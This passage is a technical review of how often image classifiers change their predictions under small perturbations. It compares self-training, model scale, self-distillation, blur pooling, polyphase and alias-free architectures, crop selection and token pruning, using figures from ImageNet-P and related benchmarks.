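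Xie and colleagues expect agreement because the teacher labels the unaltered photograph and the student, which sees a translated copy, must still give the teacher's answer. They explain dropout and stochastic depth differently. With this noise switched off, the teacher acts like an ensemble, a group of models that pool their outputs, and the student, with some of its own parts missing, must match the whole group.

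Some of the stability that self-training produces may come from consistently wrong predictions, because the student can learn the teacher's mistakes from pseudo-labels, which it could not do from correct labels. If the teacher mistakes a Kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees, the student learns to predict "Great Pyrenees" for every altered copy of the image.

### Taking the headline apart

The 27.8 is for a ResNeXt-101 that Facebook trained on Instagram photographs, and the 12.2 is for an EfficientNet-L2 tested on larger images. Xie and colleagues also tested EfficientNet-L2 without self-training, which allows a much fairer comparison. The table includes the student model from the first version of their paper. The last column is a rough conversion using AlexNet's average flip probability.

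| Network | Image size (pixels) | Accuracy on ImageNet-P (%) | mFR | Approximate FP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2, labelled images only | 224 | 80.4 | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| First-version student | 224 | 83.1 | 17.8 | 2.5 |
| Final student | 224 | 85.2 | 14.2 | 2.0 |
| EfficientNet-L2, labelled images only | 299 | 81.6 | 23.7 | 3.3 |
| First-version student | 299 | 84.3 | 16.1 | 2.3 |
| Final student | 299 | 86.4 | 12.2 | 1.7 |

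Replacing Facebook's network with an EfficientNet-L2 trained only on labelled ImageNet images lowers the mFR only slightly, from 27.8 to 27.2. Self-training then lowers it to 14.2, and larger test images lower it to 12.2. Self-training therefore accounts for about 13 of the 15.6 points in the headline improvement. An mFR of 12.2 means roughly one flip in every two 31-frame sequences, compared with one per sequence for the same network without self-training.

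Image size matters because the network resizes every frame to its training resolution, which is 475 pixels for L2. At that resolution, a one-pixel shift grows to about 2.1 pixels if the original frame was 224 pixels wide and about 1.6 pixels if it was 299. If the benchmark's larger edition uses the same pixel steps, its geometric perturbations are slightly milder. Scores measured at different image sizes shouldn't be ranked together.

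The student also became more accurate. At both model sizes, self-training reduced errors on ImageNet-P by about a quarter and the mFR by almost half. The proportionally larger drop in flips suggests, but does not prove, that higher accuracy was not the only cause.

Most of the student's remaining mistakes persist from one frame to the next. At 299 pixels it misclassifies 13.6% of frames and changes its prediction in about 1.7% of comparisons, so by the error bounds it gives both frames the same wrong label in at least roughly 12% of comparisons. That is at least about seven in eight of its errors, compared with at least about four in five for the network without self-training.

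The first version of the method trained progressively larger networks, using three unlabelled images per labelled one. The final version used L2 in all three rounds, with 14 and later 28 unlabelled images per labelled one. Flips fell by another fifth to a quarter between the first version's final student and the final version's. The heavier use of pseudo-labelled images may explain this, but accuracy also rose and the sequence of teachers changed.

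### What the noise tests leave open

Three of RandAugment's operations (brightness, translation and rotation) are also ImageNet-P perturbations, so training with it may help a model on that benchmark. Both the student and the EfficientNet-L2 without self-training used RandAugment, but the student was also trained on pseudo-labelled images augmented in this way.

Even so, the overlap can't plausibly explain the whole gain. A 13-point fall in the average of ten flip rates means the rates fell by 130 points in total. If the three shared types had flip rates near the baseline's average of 27.2, eliminating every flip on them would remove only 82 points. Including tilt, which somewhat resembles RandAugment's shearing, would raise that to 109. In that case, some of the improvement must have come from noise, blur, snow or scaling, none of which RandAugment applies. Xie and colleagues don't report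 the ten flip rates, so this can't be checked directly.

They tested the effect of the student's noise with EfficientNet-B5 as both teacher and student, removing noise from the unlabelled images but keeping it on the labelled ones. All values are ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| Training | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 83.3 | 84.0 |
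| Noisy Student Training | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| Without augmentation | 83.6 | 84.6 |
| Without augmentation, stochastic depth or dropout | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| With noise on the teacher as well | 83.7 | 84.4 |

Removing all the noise eliminates 0.8 of the 1.1 points of accuracy gained with the larger pool, and the entire gain with the smaller one. The augmentation also differs, with RandAugment used for the larger pool and only standard operations such as translation and mirroring for the smaller. Noise is therefore important for accuracy, but these tests didn't measure flips. A method can reduce errors while increasing flips, as CutMix did on CIFAR-10-P. A student trained without noise might therefore flip as rarely as the full version, or as often as a network trained without pseudo-labels.

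### Larger networks and more labelled photographs

Larger networks and more training data also make flips rarer, even without self-training. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the effect of size in two network designs trained only on ImageNet. The mFR fell from 56.4 for DenseNet-121 to 46.9 for the larger DenseNet-161, and from 52.4 for ResNeXt-50 to 43.2 for ResNeXt-101. They suggest that greater capacity and redundancy make large models more stable, which fits the scores, but they did not test this explanation separately.

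Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, separated the effect of data from that of size. Facebook had trained four ResNeXt-101 networks of increasing width to predict labels derived from users' tags on Instagram photographs, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. Orhan reports about one billion photographs, while Xie and colleagues report 3.5 billion. The narrowest network has the same design as a public network trained on ImageNet alone.

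The next table compares these results with the others. Its last column is the mFR divided by the clean error, which shows whether flips fall faster than mistakes.

| Network | Training images | Clean error (%) | mFR | mFR ÷ clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 23.9 | 58.0 | 2.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | 22.9 | 46.9 | 2.0 |
| ResNeXt-101, 64 narrow branches | ImageNet | 21.0 | 43.2 | 2.1 |
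| ResNeXt-101, 32 wider branches | ImageNet | 20.7 | 46.1 | 2.2 |
| Same design | Instagram, ImageNet | 17.8 | 38.8 | 2.2 |
| Twice the branch width | Instagram, ImageNet | 15.8 | 32.7 | 2.1 |
| Four times the width | Instagram, ImageNet | 14.9 | 29.7 | 2.0 |
| Six times the width | Instagram, ImageNet | 14.6 | 27.8 | 1.9 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet | 14.5 | 27.2 | 1.9 |
| EfficientNet-L2, final student | ImageNet, JFT | 11.6 | 14.2 | 1.2 |

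In the matched pair, pretraining on the Instagram photographs lowers the mFR by 7.3 points, from 46.1 to 38.8. Widening the network lowers it by another 11 points, to the old record of 27.8, so network size contributed more to that record than the extra data did. Part of the 7.3-point drop probably comes from the much larger amount of training that pretraining adds, rather than from what the photographs show.

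Extra data and larger models mostly reduce flips in proportion to errors. Across the ordinary networks, the ratio in the last column stays between 1.9 and 2.4, although the mFR more than halves. The self-trained student is the only clear exception, at 1.2. For the student and the ordinary EfficientNet-L2, the clean errors come from copies that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on larger images after training, while the flip counts come from copies without this step, so both ratios are approximate. The gap between 1.9 and 1.2 is probably too wide for this mismatch to explain.

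EfficientNet-L2 and a ResNet-50 trained with NoisyMix both reach an mFR near 28 using ImageNet alone, rather than a billion photographs. The ResNet-50 scores 28.5 with about 26 million weights, compared with 829 million in Facebook's largest network, but it makes many more errors. Its ratio of mFR to clean error is 1.3, close to the self-trained student's. NoisyMix and self-training both train a network to give matching outputs for altered images, which may well explain the similar ratios.

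Scale helps less for a product that shows five suggestions. In Orhan's tests, training on the Instagram photographs lowered the mean top-5 distance from 70.5 to 58.2, but then making the network six times as wide lowered it only to 52.9. Most of the second reduction came from the first doubling of width.

### Vision transformers and BiT

*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) compares ViT-L/16, a vision transformer with 305 million weights, with BiT, an enlarged ResNet with 388 million. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection much larger than the usual ImageNet, and then fine-tuned on the smaller set.

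ViT-L/16 had an mFR of 33.1 and a mean top-5 distance of 50.2, while BiT had 50.0 and 76.7. The same comparison lists a ResNet-50 with an mFR of 58 and a mean top-5 distance of 82. The 82 is probably a copying error, since Hendrycks and Dietterich report a mean of 78.3 and give 82 for Gaussian noise alone.

BiT is a very large network trained on extra data, yet its predictions flip more often than those of the much smaller DenseNet-161, which was trained only on ImageNet. This is surprising given the Instagram experiment, and evidently size and extra data don't guarantee a low mFR.

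The test itself may be part of the explanation. The two networks have almost equal published accuracies, 85.2% for ViT-L/16 and 84.7% for BiT. But when Paul and Chen ran both on 1,000 ordinary validation images as a baseline for another experiment, ViT-L/16 scored 83% and BiT 79%. The image size or preparation may have lowered BiT's accuracy. If the same happened in the flip test, BiT's clean error there was about 21%, and its mFR of 50 would be 2.4 times that error, the same ratio as ResNet-50's. ViT-L/16's ratio would be 1.9, similar to that of the other large networks.

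Paul and Chen credit the transformer's stability mainly to its attention layers. Their evidence includes maps of the image regions that the network relies on, and a test in which ViT-L/16 still outperformed BiT when squares covered part of the image. Neither changes the attention layers while holding the rest of the network fixed. The ViT-B/16 that Tang and colleagues trained changed its predictions more often than the original ResNet-50. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their designs, but it shows that attention alone is not enough to prevent flips.

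### Self-distillation between views

DINO, which Meta introduced in 2021, trains a network without labels, whereas Noisy Student Training needs a teacher trained on labels. DINO crops and alters a photograph in several ways and trains a student to match a teacher's output for a different view of the same photograph. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights, so the network in effect learns from itself, which is called self-distillation. The outputs are scores for unnamed categories, and engineers add a classifier later.

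Without fixed labels, a network could match all views perfectly by giving every photograph the same output. DINO prevents this by adjusting the teacher's outputs so that no single category dominates and each output still clearly favours some categories over others. Related methods compare views with other losses. According to *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), BYOL uses the squared difference between normalised outputs, and SimSiam uses the angle between them.

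Matching views seems to help on corrupted images. *MultiMAE* (2022) compares vision transformers of the same size, all fine-tuned on ImageNet. DINO and MoCo-v3, which both match views, had relative corruption errors of 45.5 and 46.2, while supervised training gave 49.7. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture without comparing views, had 51.6. Its clean accuracy was still slightly higher than DINO's, at 83.3% against 83.1%.

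This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns errors rather than flips, and the training recipe matters as much as the method. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) reports a corruption error of 45.8 for a supervised transformer of the same size, almost level with DINO. The benefit of size also depends on the training. In the same paper, corruption error fell from 51.7 to 33.8 between the smallest and largest transformers with MAE, but only from 45.8 to 41.3 with supervised training.

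The main evidence on how often DINO-family models change their predictions is still DINOv2's high consistency under one-pixel crop shifts. That test did not include a supervised model with the same design and training data as DINOv2.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a matched comparison in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. They tested DINOv2 and CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, both with the same transformer design, ViT-L/14. They made several altered versions of each photograph and found the smallest ball that contains all the resulting embeddings. A radius of 0 means the alterations don't change the embedding, and 1 is the maximum.

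DINOv2 had a smaller radius than CLIP for six of nine kinds of alteration, such as JPEG compression (0.038 against 0.084), and a larger radius for the other three, such as defocus blur (0.146 against 0.108). The larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one, but the larger CLIP models were mostly less stable than the smaller ones.

These radii don't directly measure how often predictions change, because the two models may differ in how far an embedding must move before the label changes. The training data also differ, with 142 million images for DINOv2 and 400 million captioned images for CLIP.

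Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP by self-distillation on 20,000 unlabelled photographs. One part of the loss pulled the embedding of a JPEG-compressed copy towards that of the original, and the other kept the new model's embeddings close to the old model's. The embeddings became more stable and accuracy hardly changed. Without the second part, stability still improved but the model became less useful.

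### Self-training during use

A model can also keep learning from pseudo-labels after deployment. In *Adapting ImageNet-scale models to complex distribution shifts with self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) used a trained network to label corrupted test images, then trained it on those labels. They updated only the scaling and shifting parameters of batch normalisation, a tiny part of the network.

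Wrong pseudo-labels are a serious danger here, because the network can reinforce its own mistakes. Rusak and colleagues therefore replaced the cross-entropy with

$$\ell = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad q = 0.8,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the pseudo-label. If $p$ is 0.01, the usual loss is 4.6, but this one is only 1.2 and can never exceed 1.25. A single bad label then has limited influence.

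Rusak and colleagues' method lowered the relative corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 50.5, and that of the self-trained EfficientNet-L2 from 28.3 to 22.0. Pseudo-labels can thus help even a model already trained on 130 million of them. Rusak and colleagues report errors, not flips. If the network updates itself between two frames, the predicted label can change even when the frames are identical, so a fair test of flips would require freezing the weights before comparing frames.

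Newer work focuses on choosing better pseudo-labels. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes methods that correct pseudo-labels by taking a vote among similar images or combining several predictions. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) starts with the images that have the widest prediction margins and gradually adds others. It also trains the model so that its predictions on strongly altered copies of an image match those of a slowly changing teacher on mildly altered copies.

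*Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch* (2026) instead favours images whose predicted label stays the same as training proceeds. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, 97.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong in the least stable group, compared with 7.8% in the most stable. Even among confident predictions, 93% of the stable ones were right, compared with 71% of the unstable ones. Kalita and Singh found that stability under perturbations added almost no information beyond confidence, but here the image stays the same and the model changes, so the two results don't conflict.

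None of these papers counts flips between perturbed copies for models trained with and without pseudo-labels. Recent flip counts don't isolate the effect of pseudo-labels either. Wani and colleagues, for example, compare vision-language models whose training differs in many respects. The EfficientNet-L2 comparison from 2019 and 2020 remains the most direct evidence that self-training reduces flips.

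### Accuracy, scale, noise or unlabelled images

Better accuracy explains part of that reduction, and the earlier table allows a rough estimate of how much. Self-training lowered EfficientNet-L2's clean error from 14.5% to 11.6%. If flips fell in proportion to errors, the mFR would drop from 27.2 to about 21.8. Among Orhan's networks, the mFR falls about 3 points for each point of reduction in clean error, which would give about 18.5. Extending that trend gives zero flips at an error of about 5%, so it probably exaggerates the effect at low error rates. The measured value is 14.2. Accuracy may therefore account for between two fifths and two thirds of the 13-point improvement.

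Model size can't explain the rest of the reduction in flips, because the network is the same size with and without self-training. Self-training may still reduce flips only in large networks. Xie and colleagues used it to improve the accuracy of a ResNet-50 and every EfficientNet from B0 to B7, but they counted flips only for the larger EfficientNet-L2.

The remaining possible explanations are the noise, the unlabelled images and the longer training that comes with them. Noise alone is not enough, since the baseline was already trained with RandAugment on its labelled images. Extra images alone also seem unlikely to be enough, because the Instagram photographs reduced flips only about as much as they reduced errors. The most plausible explanation is the combination of noise and extra images, in which the student must match a fixed target for each of a vast number of varied photographs despite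 the noise. This agrees with the AugMix and NoisyMix results, but it is an inference from networks that differ in many other ways.

Xie and colleagues trained networks that could test whether Noisy Student Training itself reduces prediction changes. An EfficientNet-B5 trained with this method has an accuracy of 85.1%, and a larger B7 trained without it has 85.0%. If the B5 changed its predictions clearly less often on ImageNet-P, neither accuracy nor model size could explain the difference, although the comparison would have to allow for the B7's larger input images.

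Counting flips for the B5 variants in the noise tests would then show whether the noise or the images make predictions more stable. If the student trained without noise on 130 million pseudo-labelled photographs flipped about as rarely as the full version, the photographs or the longer training would explain the improvement. If it flipped about as often as the B5 trained on labels alone, the noise would explain it. The results should include all ten flip probabilities, with each training run repeated several times to average out chance differences. The public YFCC100M collection could replace Google's private one, because Xie and colleagues obtained nearly the same accuracy for B5 with it (85.0% instead of 85.1%).

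## Changes to the network and to inference

Training on shifted images can teach a network to ignore small shifts, but the effect carries over poorly to images unlike those in the training set. Chaman and Dokmanić trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with random cyclic shifts. Its prediction stayed the same for 97.8% of shifts of up to three pixels on ordinary test images, but for only 84.9% when the same images were turned upside down. Accuracy also fell from 94% to 45% on the upside-down images, so some of the extra changes in prediction may have occurred because the top class scores were more often nearly tied. A ResNet-18 with a redesigned downsampling step, trained without any shifted images, kept the same prediction for 100% of shifts on both sets.

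### Downsampling a shifted signal

A typical convolutional network halves the width and height of its feature maps several times by keeping only every second value in each row and column. Shifting the image by one pixel can change which values the network keeps.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows how a small shift in the input can change the output of max pooling, a common way to downsample. Taking the larger value of each pair turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row cyclically by one place before pooling changes the result to 1, 1, 1, 1.

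Zhang splits max pooling into two steps to find the cause. The first takes the larger of two neighbours at every position, and the second keeps every other result. The first step is harmless because its output shifts along with the row. The second step causes the problem, so Zhang blurs the values just before it. In this example, the blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour.

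| | Without blur | With blur |
|---|---|---|
| Values before downsampling | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 |
| Every second value, original row | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 |
| Every second value, shifted row | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

The shift raises the average of the remaining values from 0.5 to 1 without the blur. With the blur, the average is 0.75 both before and after the shift, so the shift would not change the label if the network averaged its maps at this point.

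Usually more layers follow, and they contain non-linear activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.6 from every value and applies ReLU. The original row becomes 0, 0.4, 0, 0.4, with an average of 0.2, and the shifted row becomes 0.15 everywhere, so the averages differ again. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that even a perfect blur leaves this problem, so blurring reduces the effect of a shift without removing it.

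An unmodified network that halves its resolution five times is exactly stable only under cyclic shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in each direction, which make up one in 1,024 possible shifts. A network could avoid the problem by never downsampling, but the extra computation and memory make that impractical for large networks.

### Blur pooling

Zhang added blurring before the downsampling steps of several standard networks. A ResNet-50 gave two randomly shifted crops of the same ImageNet picture the same label 89.2% of the time without blurring and 91.3% of the time with the widest of three blurs. Doubling the number of layers instead of blurring raised this rate to only 89.8%. Blurring also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, which is surprising because it discards detail.

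On ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and colleagues list an mFR of 51.2 for blur pooling and 57.2 for the standard ResNet-50. For translation, the perturbation that blur pooling addresses, it lowers the flip rate from 43 to 34, but AugMix, a training method, reaches 25 with ordinary downsampling. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because Hendrycks and colleagues used a blur-pooling network that Zhang had released and trained the others themselves. Against Zhang's own baseline of 58.0, blur pooling lowers the mFR by 6.8 points instead of 6.0.

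In Zhang's measurements, the share of comparisons in which the prediction flipped fell from 7.9% to 6.9%. Translation flips fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, while brightness flips rose slightly, from 3.0% to 3.2%. Overall, flips fell by 13% but errors on clean images fell by only about 4%, so better accuracy probably explains little of the improvement.

Zhang also trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with and without random shifts, which separates the effect of training from that of the blur. The table gives the percentage of image pairs that received the same label under random cyclic shifts.

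| Training images | No blur | Widest blur |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | 88.1 | 98.1 |
| Randomly shifted | 96.6 | 98.8 |

Blurring alone improved consistency more than training on shifted images alone, and combining the two improved it most. When Zhang let training adjust the weights of a five-value blur, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. The label loss doesn't reward consistency, so minimizing that loss doesn't specifically preserve a blur that improves consistency.

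### Choosing the sampling grid by content

Chaman and Dokmanić's redesign, adaptive polyphase sampling, makes the label exactly stable under whole-pixel cyclic shifts. A row $x$ offers two grids to sample from, the even positions and the odd ones. In the notation of *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021), the values on them are

$$y_0(n) = x(2n), \qquad y_1(n) = x(2n+1).$$

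Ordinary downsampling always keeps $y_0$. Adaptive polyphase sampling sums the squared values on each grid and keeps the grid with the larger total.

The values in the earlier example were 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The even positions hold 0, 1, 0, 1, which total 2, and the odd positions hold 1, 1, 1, 1, which total 4, so the network keeps the four ones. A one-place shift moves those four ones to the even positions, but their total is still 4, so the network keeps them again.

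The same reasoning covers the whole network:

1. A cyclic shift by whole pixels moves the values without altering them. The shifted map therefore splits into the same sets of values, in a different order and perhaps each moved along.
2. The totals ignore order and position, so the network keeps the same set.
3. Convolutions that wrap around at the edges, and activations that treat each value separately, only carry the remaining shift forward.
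4. The final average over all positions removes that shift, which leaves identical class scores.

Halving both dimensions of an image gives four grids instead of two. The rule can fail only when two grids have exactly equal totals, which happened for at most 10 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

This argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so even an untrained network is perfectly consistent. On ImageNet, polyphase sampling raised the consistency of a ResNet-18 from 80.4% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. Both networks were trained without random shifts, which probably made the baseline weaker than usual. In *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022), the network also learned the rule for choosing a grid and reached 69.1% accuracy.

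### Half-pixel shifts and alias-free networks

A moving camera rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels. After a half-pixel shift, each pixel value is a blend of neighbouring old values, so the sampling grids no longer hold the same values as before. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, a ConvNeXt with polyphase sampling kept its label under nearly 100% of whole-pixel shifts but only 93.2% of half-pixel shifts, only slightly above the ordinary network's 92.0%.

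The alternative is to treat the pixels as samples of a smooth, continuous image. The samples determine that image exactly if it contains no pattern too fine for the grid. A pattern that is too fine looks like a coarser one after sampling, which is called aliasing. Aliasing can also make wheels in films seem to turn backwards. If no layer causes aliasing, the network in effect processes the continuous image, and moving that image by any fraction of a pixel moves every internal map with it.

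The alias-free ConvNeXt changes three kinds of layer. In one, it removes all frequencies too high for the smaller grid to represent before downsampling. In another, it rescales all of the layer's values by one common factor, whereas the original ConvNeXt uses a different factor at every position.

The activation function is harder to fix. ReLU has a sharp corner, and functions like it create arbitrarily high frequencies. A polynomial creates only a limited range. Squaring a wave, for instance, at most doubles its frequency, because

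$$\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos 2\theta).$$

If the highest frequency in the input is $B$, a polynomial of degree $d$ produces frequencies up to $dB$. Suppose the network first makes the grid $z$ times finer, so that it can represent frequencies up to $zB$. Anything higher folds back, and $dB$ lands at $2zB - dB$. This does no harm as long as it lands at $B$ or above, since a filter then removes everything above $B$. The condition is

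$$z \ge \frac{d+1}{2}.$$

The alias-free ConvNeXt uses polynomials of degree 2, for which a grid 1.5 times finer would be enough, and doubles the grid.

This network predicted the same label under 100% of whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts. Its accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 82.1% for the ordinary version. Training took 418 hours instead of 84, and classifying an image took 9.2 milliseconds instead of 1.4.

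### Shift-stable vision transformers

A vision transformer downsamples when it cuts the image into patches, and with 16-by-16-pixel patches, the grid can be placed in 256 different positions. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues adapted polyphase sampling to transformers, which makes the predicted labels stable under whole-pixel cyclic shifts. Michaeli and Soudry did the same for the XCiT transformer and also built an alias-free version of it.

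The alias-free version needs a suitable form of attention. Standard attention compares tokens at different positions and applies softmax to the results, which breaks the exact relationship under fractional shifts. XCiT compares channels instead, where a channel is one entry of every token, read across all positions. To compare two channels $a$ and $b$, it computes $\sum_n a(n)\,b(n)$. If both move by the same amount, this sum stays the same. Michaeli and Soudry show that any attention of the form

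$$Q\, f(K^{\top}V)$$

has the property they need. Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three weighted combinations of the tokens' channels, and $f$ is any function. The product $K^{\top}V$ consists of such sums and does not change, while $Q$ moves with the image, so the output moves with the image too.

The results on ImageNet, in percent, are:

| Model | Accuracy | Same label, whole-pixel shift | Same label, half-pixel shift |
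|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 |
| with polyphase sampling | 68.4 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| with polyphase sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 |
| alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 |

Under half-pixel shifts, polyphase sampling lowers the smaller model's flip rate from 18.0% to 12.5%, and the alias-free design lowers it to 1.3%. The alias-free model's consistency is slightly below 100% because it keeps XCiT's usual activation, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Using polynomial activations throughout raised consistency under whole-pixel shifts to 99.7% but lowered accuracy to 65.8%, so Michaeli and Soudry kept GELU and gave up an exact guarantee. Training the larger alias-free model took 487 hours, compared with 98 for the polyphase model and 69 for the ordinary one.

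### From cyclic shifts to crop shifts

All these guarantees assume cyclic shifts, and Shifman and Weiss object that a turning camera doesn't produce them. *Alias-Free Convnets* gives two exceptions. An object on a uniform background, as in many retinal photographs, looks the same after a cyclic shift as after an ordinary one, and a 360-degree panoramic camera produces horizontal cyclic shifts when it turns.

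Redesigned networks still do better than ordinary ones under crop shifts. A one-pixel crop shift can change the predicted label for 2.7% of images with the alias-free ConvNeXt and 10.2% with a small ordinary one. (The 11% in Shifman and Weiss's abstract refers to changes in the nearest neighbour, not in the label.) *Alias-Free Convnets* also reports that, under the worst crop shift of up to ten pixels, the alias-free network was 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one and 2 points more accurate than the polyphase one, although it was less accurate on unshifted images.

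Polyphase sampling lost more of its advantage when Chaman and Dokmanić added a three-pixel border of zeros to CIFAR-10 images and cropped them at random. Consistency was 90.8% for an ordinary ResNet-18, 95.1% with either polyphase sampling or a wide blur, and 96.3% with both.

### Robust Inference by Crop Selection

Shifman and Weiss propose Robust Inference by Crop Selection, a method for handling crop shifts without changing the network or its weights. It scores every possible smaller crop of the image, keeps those that score higher than all eight of their neighbours, and passes only the highest-scoring one to the classifier.

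The score is deterministic and depends only on the pixels inside the crop. When the camera moves by a pixel, nearly all the old crops still exist in the new image, with the same pixels and therefore the same scores. The method usually selects the same crop again, so the classifier receives exactly the same input. The score doesn't need to locate the object. One version multiplies the pixels by fixed random numbers, and another uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to blob-like regions.

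A counting argument turns this into a guarantee. For an image $n$ pixels wide and crops $k$ pixels wide, there are $n-k+1$ crop positions in each direction. Shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels bring the total to $n-k+1+2\Delta$, of which $n-k+1-2\Delta$ are present in every shifted version. If the best crop of all is one of these, every version selects it. If it is equally likely to be at any position, the probability that all versions select the same crop is at least

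$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Shifman and Weiss used 224-pixel images and 140-pixel crops. For one-pixel shifts, 83² of the 87² crops, or 91.0%, are common to all versions. This figure is an average over images and assumes that every crop is equally likely to be selected, which is only approximately true of a real scoring function.

The next table shows the results on their 1,000 ImageNet images, in percent, using the Mexican hat filter for crop selection.

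| Model | Accuracy | Same label, every shift up to 1 pixel | Same label, every shift up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29 | 89.79 | 75.18 |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 74.91 | 97.28 | 87.67 |
| ConvNeXt-T with crop selection | 72.87 | 97.94 | 82.95 |
| DINOv2 | 84.11 | 93.45 | 84.16 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.43 | 98.78 | 89.45 |

With crop selection, a one-pixel shift can change DINOv2's prediction on 1.22% of images, down from 6.55%. Accuracy falls by 1.7 points because the classifier receives only 39% of the image's area. ConvNeXt-T loses 5.4 points, which makes it less accurate than the alias-free network. The alias-free network is also more stable under larger shifts, but it takes five times as long to train as an ordinary network, whereas crop selection needs no training.

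The 91.0% guarantee alone adds little for DINOv2's labels, since the model already achieves 93.45% without it. The measured figure is higher than the guarantee because a good classifier often gives the same label even when the selected crop changes. The guarantee matters much more for the internal representation, where the share of images whose nearest neighbour stays the same under every one-pixel shift rises from 62.4% to 95.1%.

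Larger crops would preserve more accuracy but weaken the guarantee. By the same formula, selecting 224-pixel crops from a 256-pixel image guarantees only 78%.

If the crops wrap around the image edges, a cyclic shift leaves the set of crops unchanged, so the predicted label never changes. DINOv2 then has an accuracy of 83.9%, almost the same as without crop selection. Shifman and Weiss compare this with 82.1% for the alias-free ConvNeXt, but *Alias-Free Convnets* reports 82.1% for the polyphase network and 81.0% for the alias-free one.

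The proof requires the pixels inside the crop to stay exactly the same. Noise or a change in brightness alters every score and could cause a distant crop to be selected, especially with the random filter. Crop selection could therefore increase flips under perturbations other than shifts, so an engineer should test for this before using it.

### Discarding tokens to save computation

Some changes to inference make flips more common. The computation a vision transformer needs grows quickly with the number of tokens, so engineers often discard or merge tokens partway through the network. *Prune-and-Merge* (Vatsal, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) does both at three of the twelve layers in ViT-Base, without retraining. At each of these layers, it keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, fuses the others into one, and merges pairs of similar tokens among those it kept.

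Using 100 ImageNet classes, they measured how often the predicted label changed when they rotated a picture, varied its colours or mirrored it. All values below except those in the first column are percentages.

| Share of tokens kept at each stage | Accuracy | Flips, rotation | Flips, colour | Flips, mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.5 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 95.4 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
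| 0.7 | 95.2 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 35.5 | 34.6 |

The abstract's claim that the method preserves stability under common transformations is roughly true when each stage keeps 90% of the tokens. It is not true when each stage keeps 25%, which leaves about 3 of the original 196 tokens after all three stages.

The middle rows matter more in practice, because few people would accept an accuracy of 71%. Keeping 70% of the tokens at each stage lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points but nearly doubles the flips under colour changes. Keeping half of them cuts computation by about half and quadruples those flips. Measuring only accuracy would miss most of this harm. One plausible cause is that selecting tokens, like ordinary downsampling, involves an abrupt choice that a small change in the image can alter, though Vatsal and colleagues did not test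 this.

### Guarantees and training compared

An architectural guarantee holds for any image, including images unlike the training data. On corrupted photographs, shifts by fractions of a pixel reduced the accuracy of the ordinary and polyphase ConvNeXts, but not that of the alias-free network. The reductions grew with the strength of the corruption, to as much as 23% in relative terms.

But the guarantee covers only the shifts in the proof. Blur pooling offers no guarantee, but it has scores for all ten ImageNet-P perturbation types, so it can stand in for the architectural approach in a comparison with AugMix. These are average flip rates for ResNet-50, calculated from the results of Hendrycks and colleagues:

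| Perturbations | Standard | Blur pooling | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, rotation, tilt, scaling | 50.5 | 41.5 | 31.3 |
| Noise, blur, snow, brightness | 61.7 | 57.7 | 41.3 |

Blur pooling lowers the geometric flip rates by 18% and the other flip rates by 6%. Training with AugMix lowers them by 38% and 33%, respectively, so it is the better first step for a camera that faces changing light and weather as well as movement.

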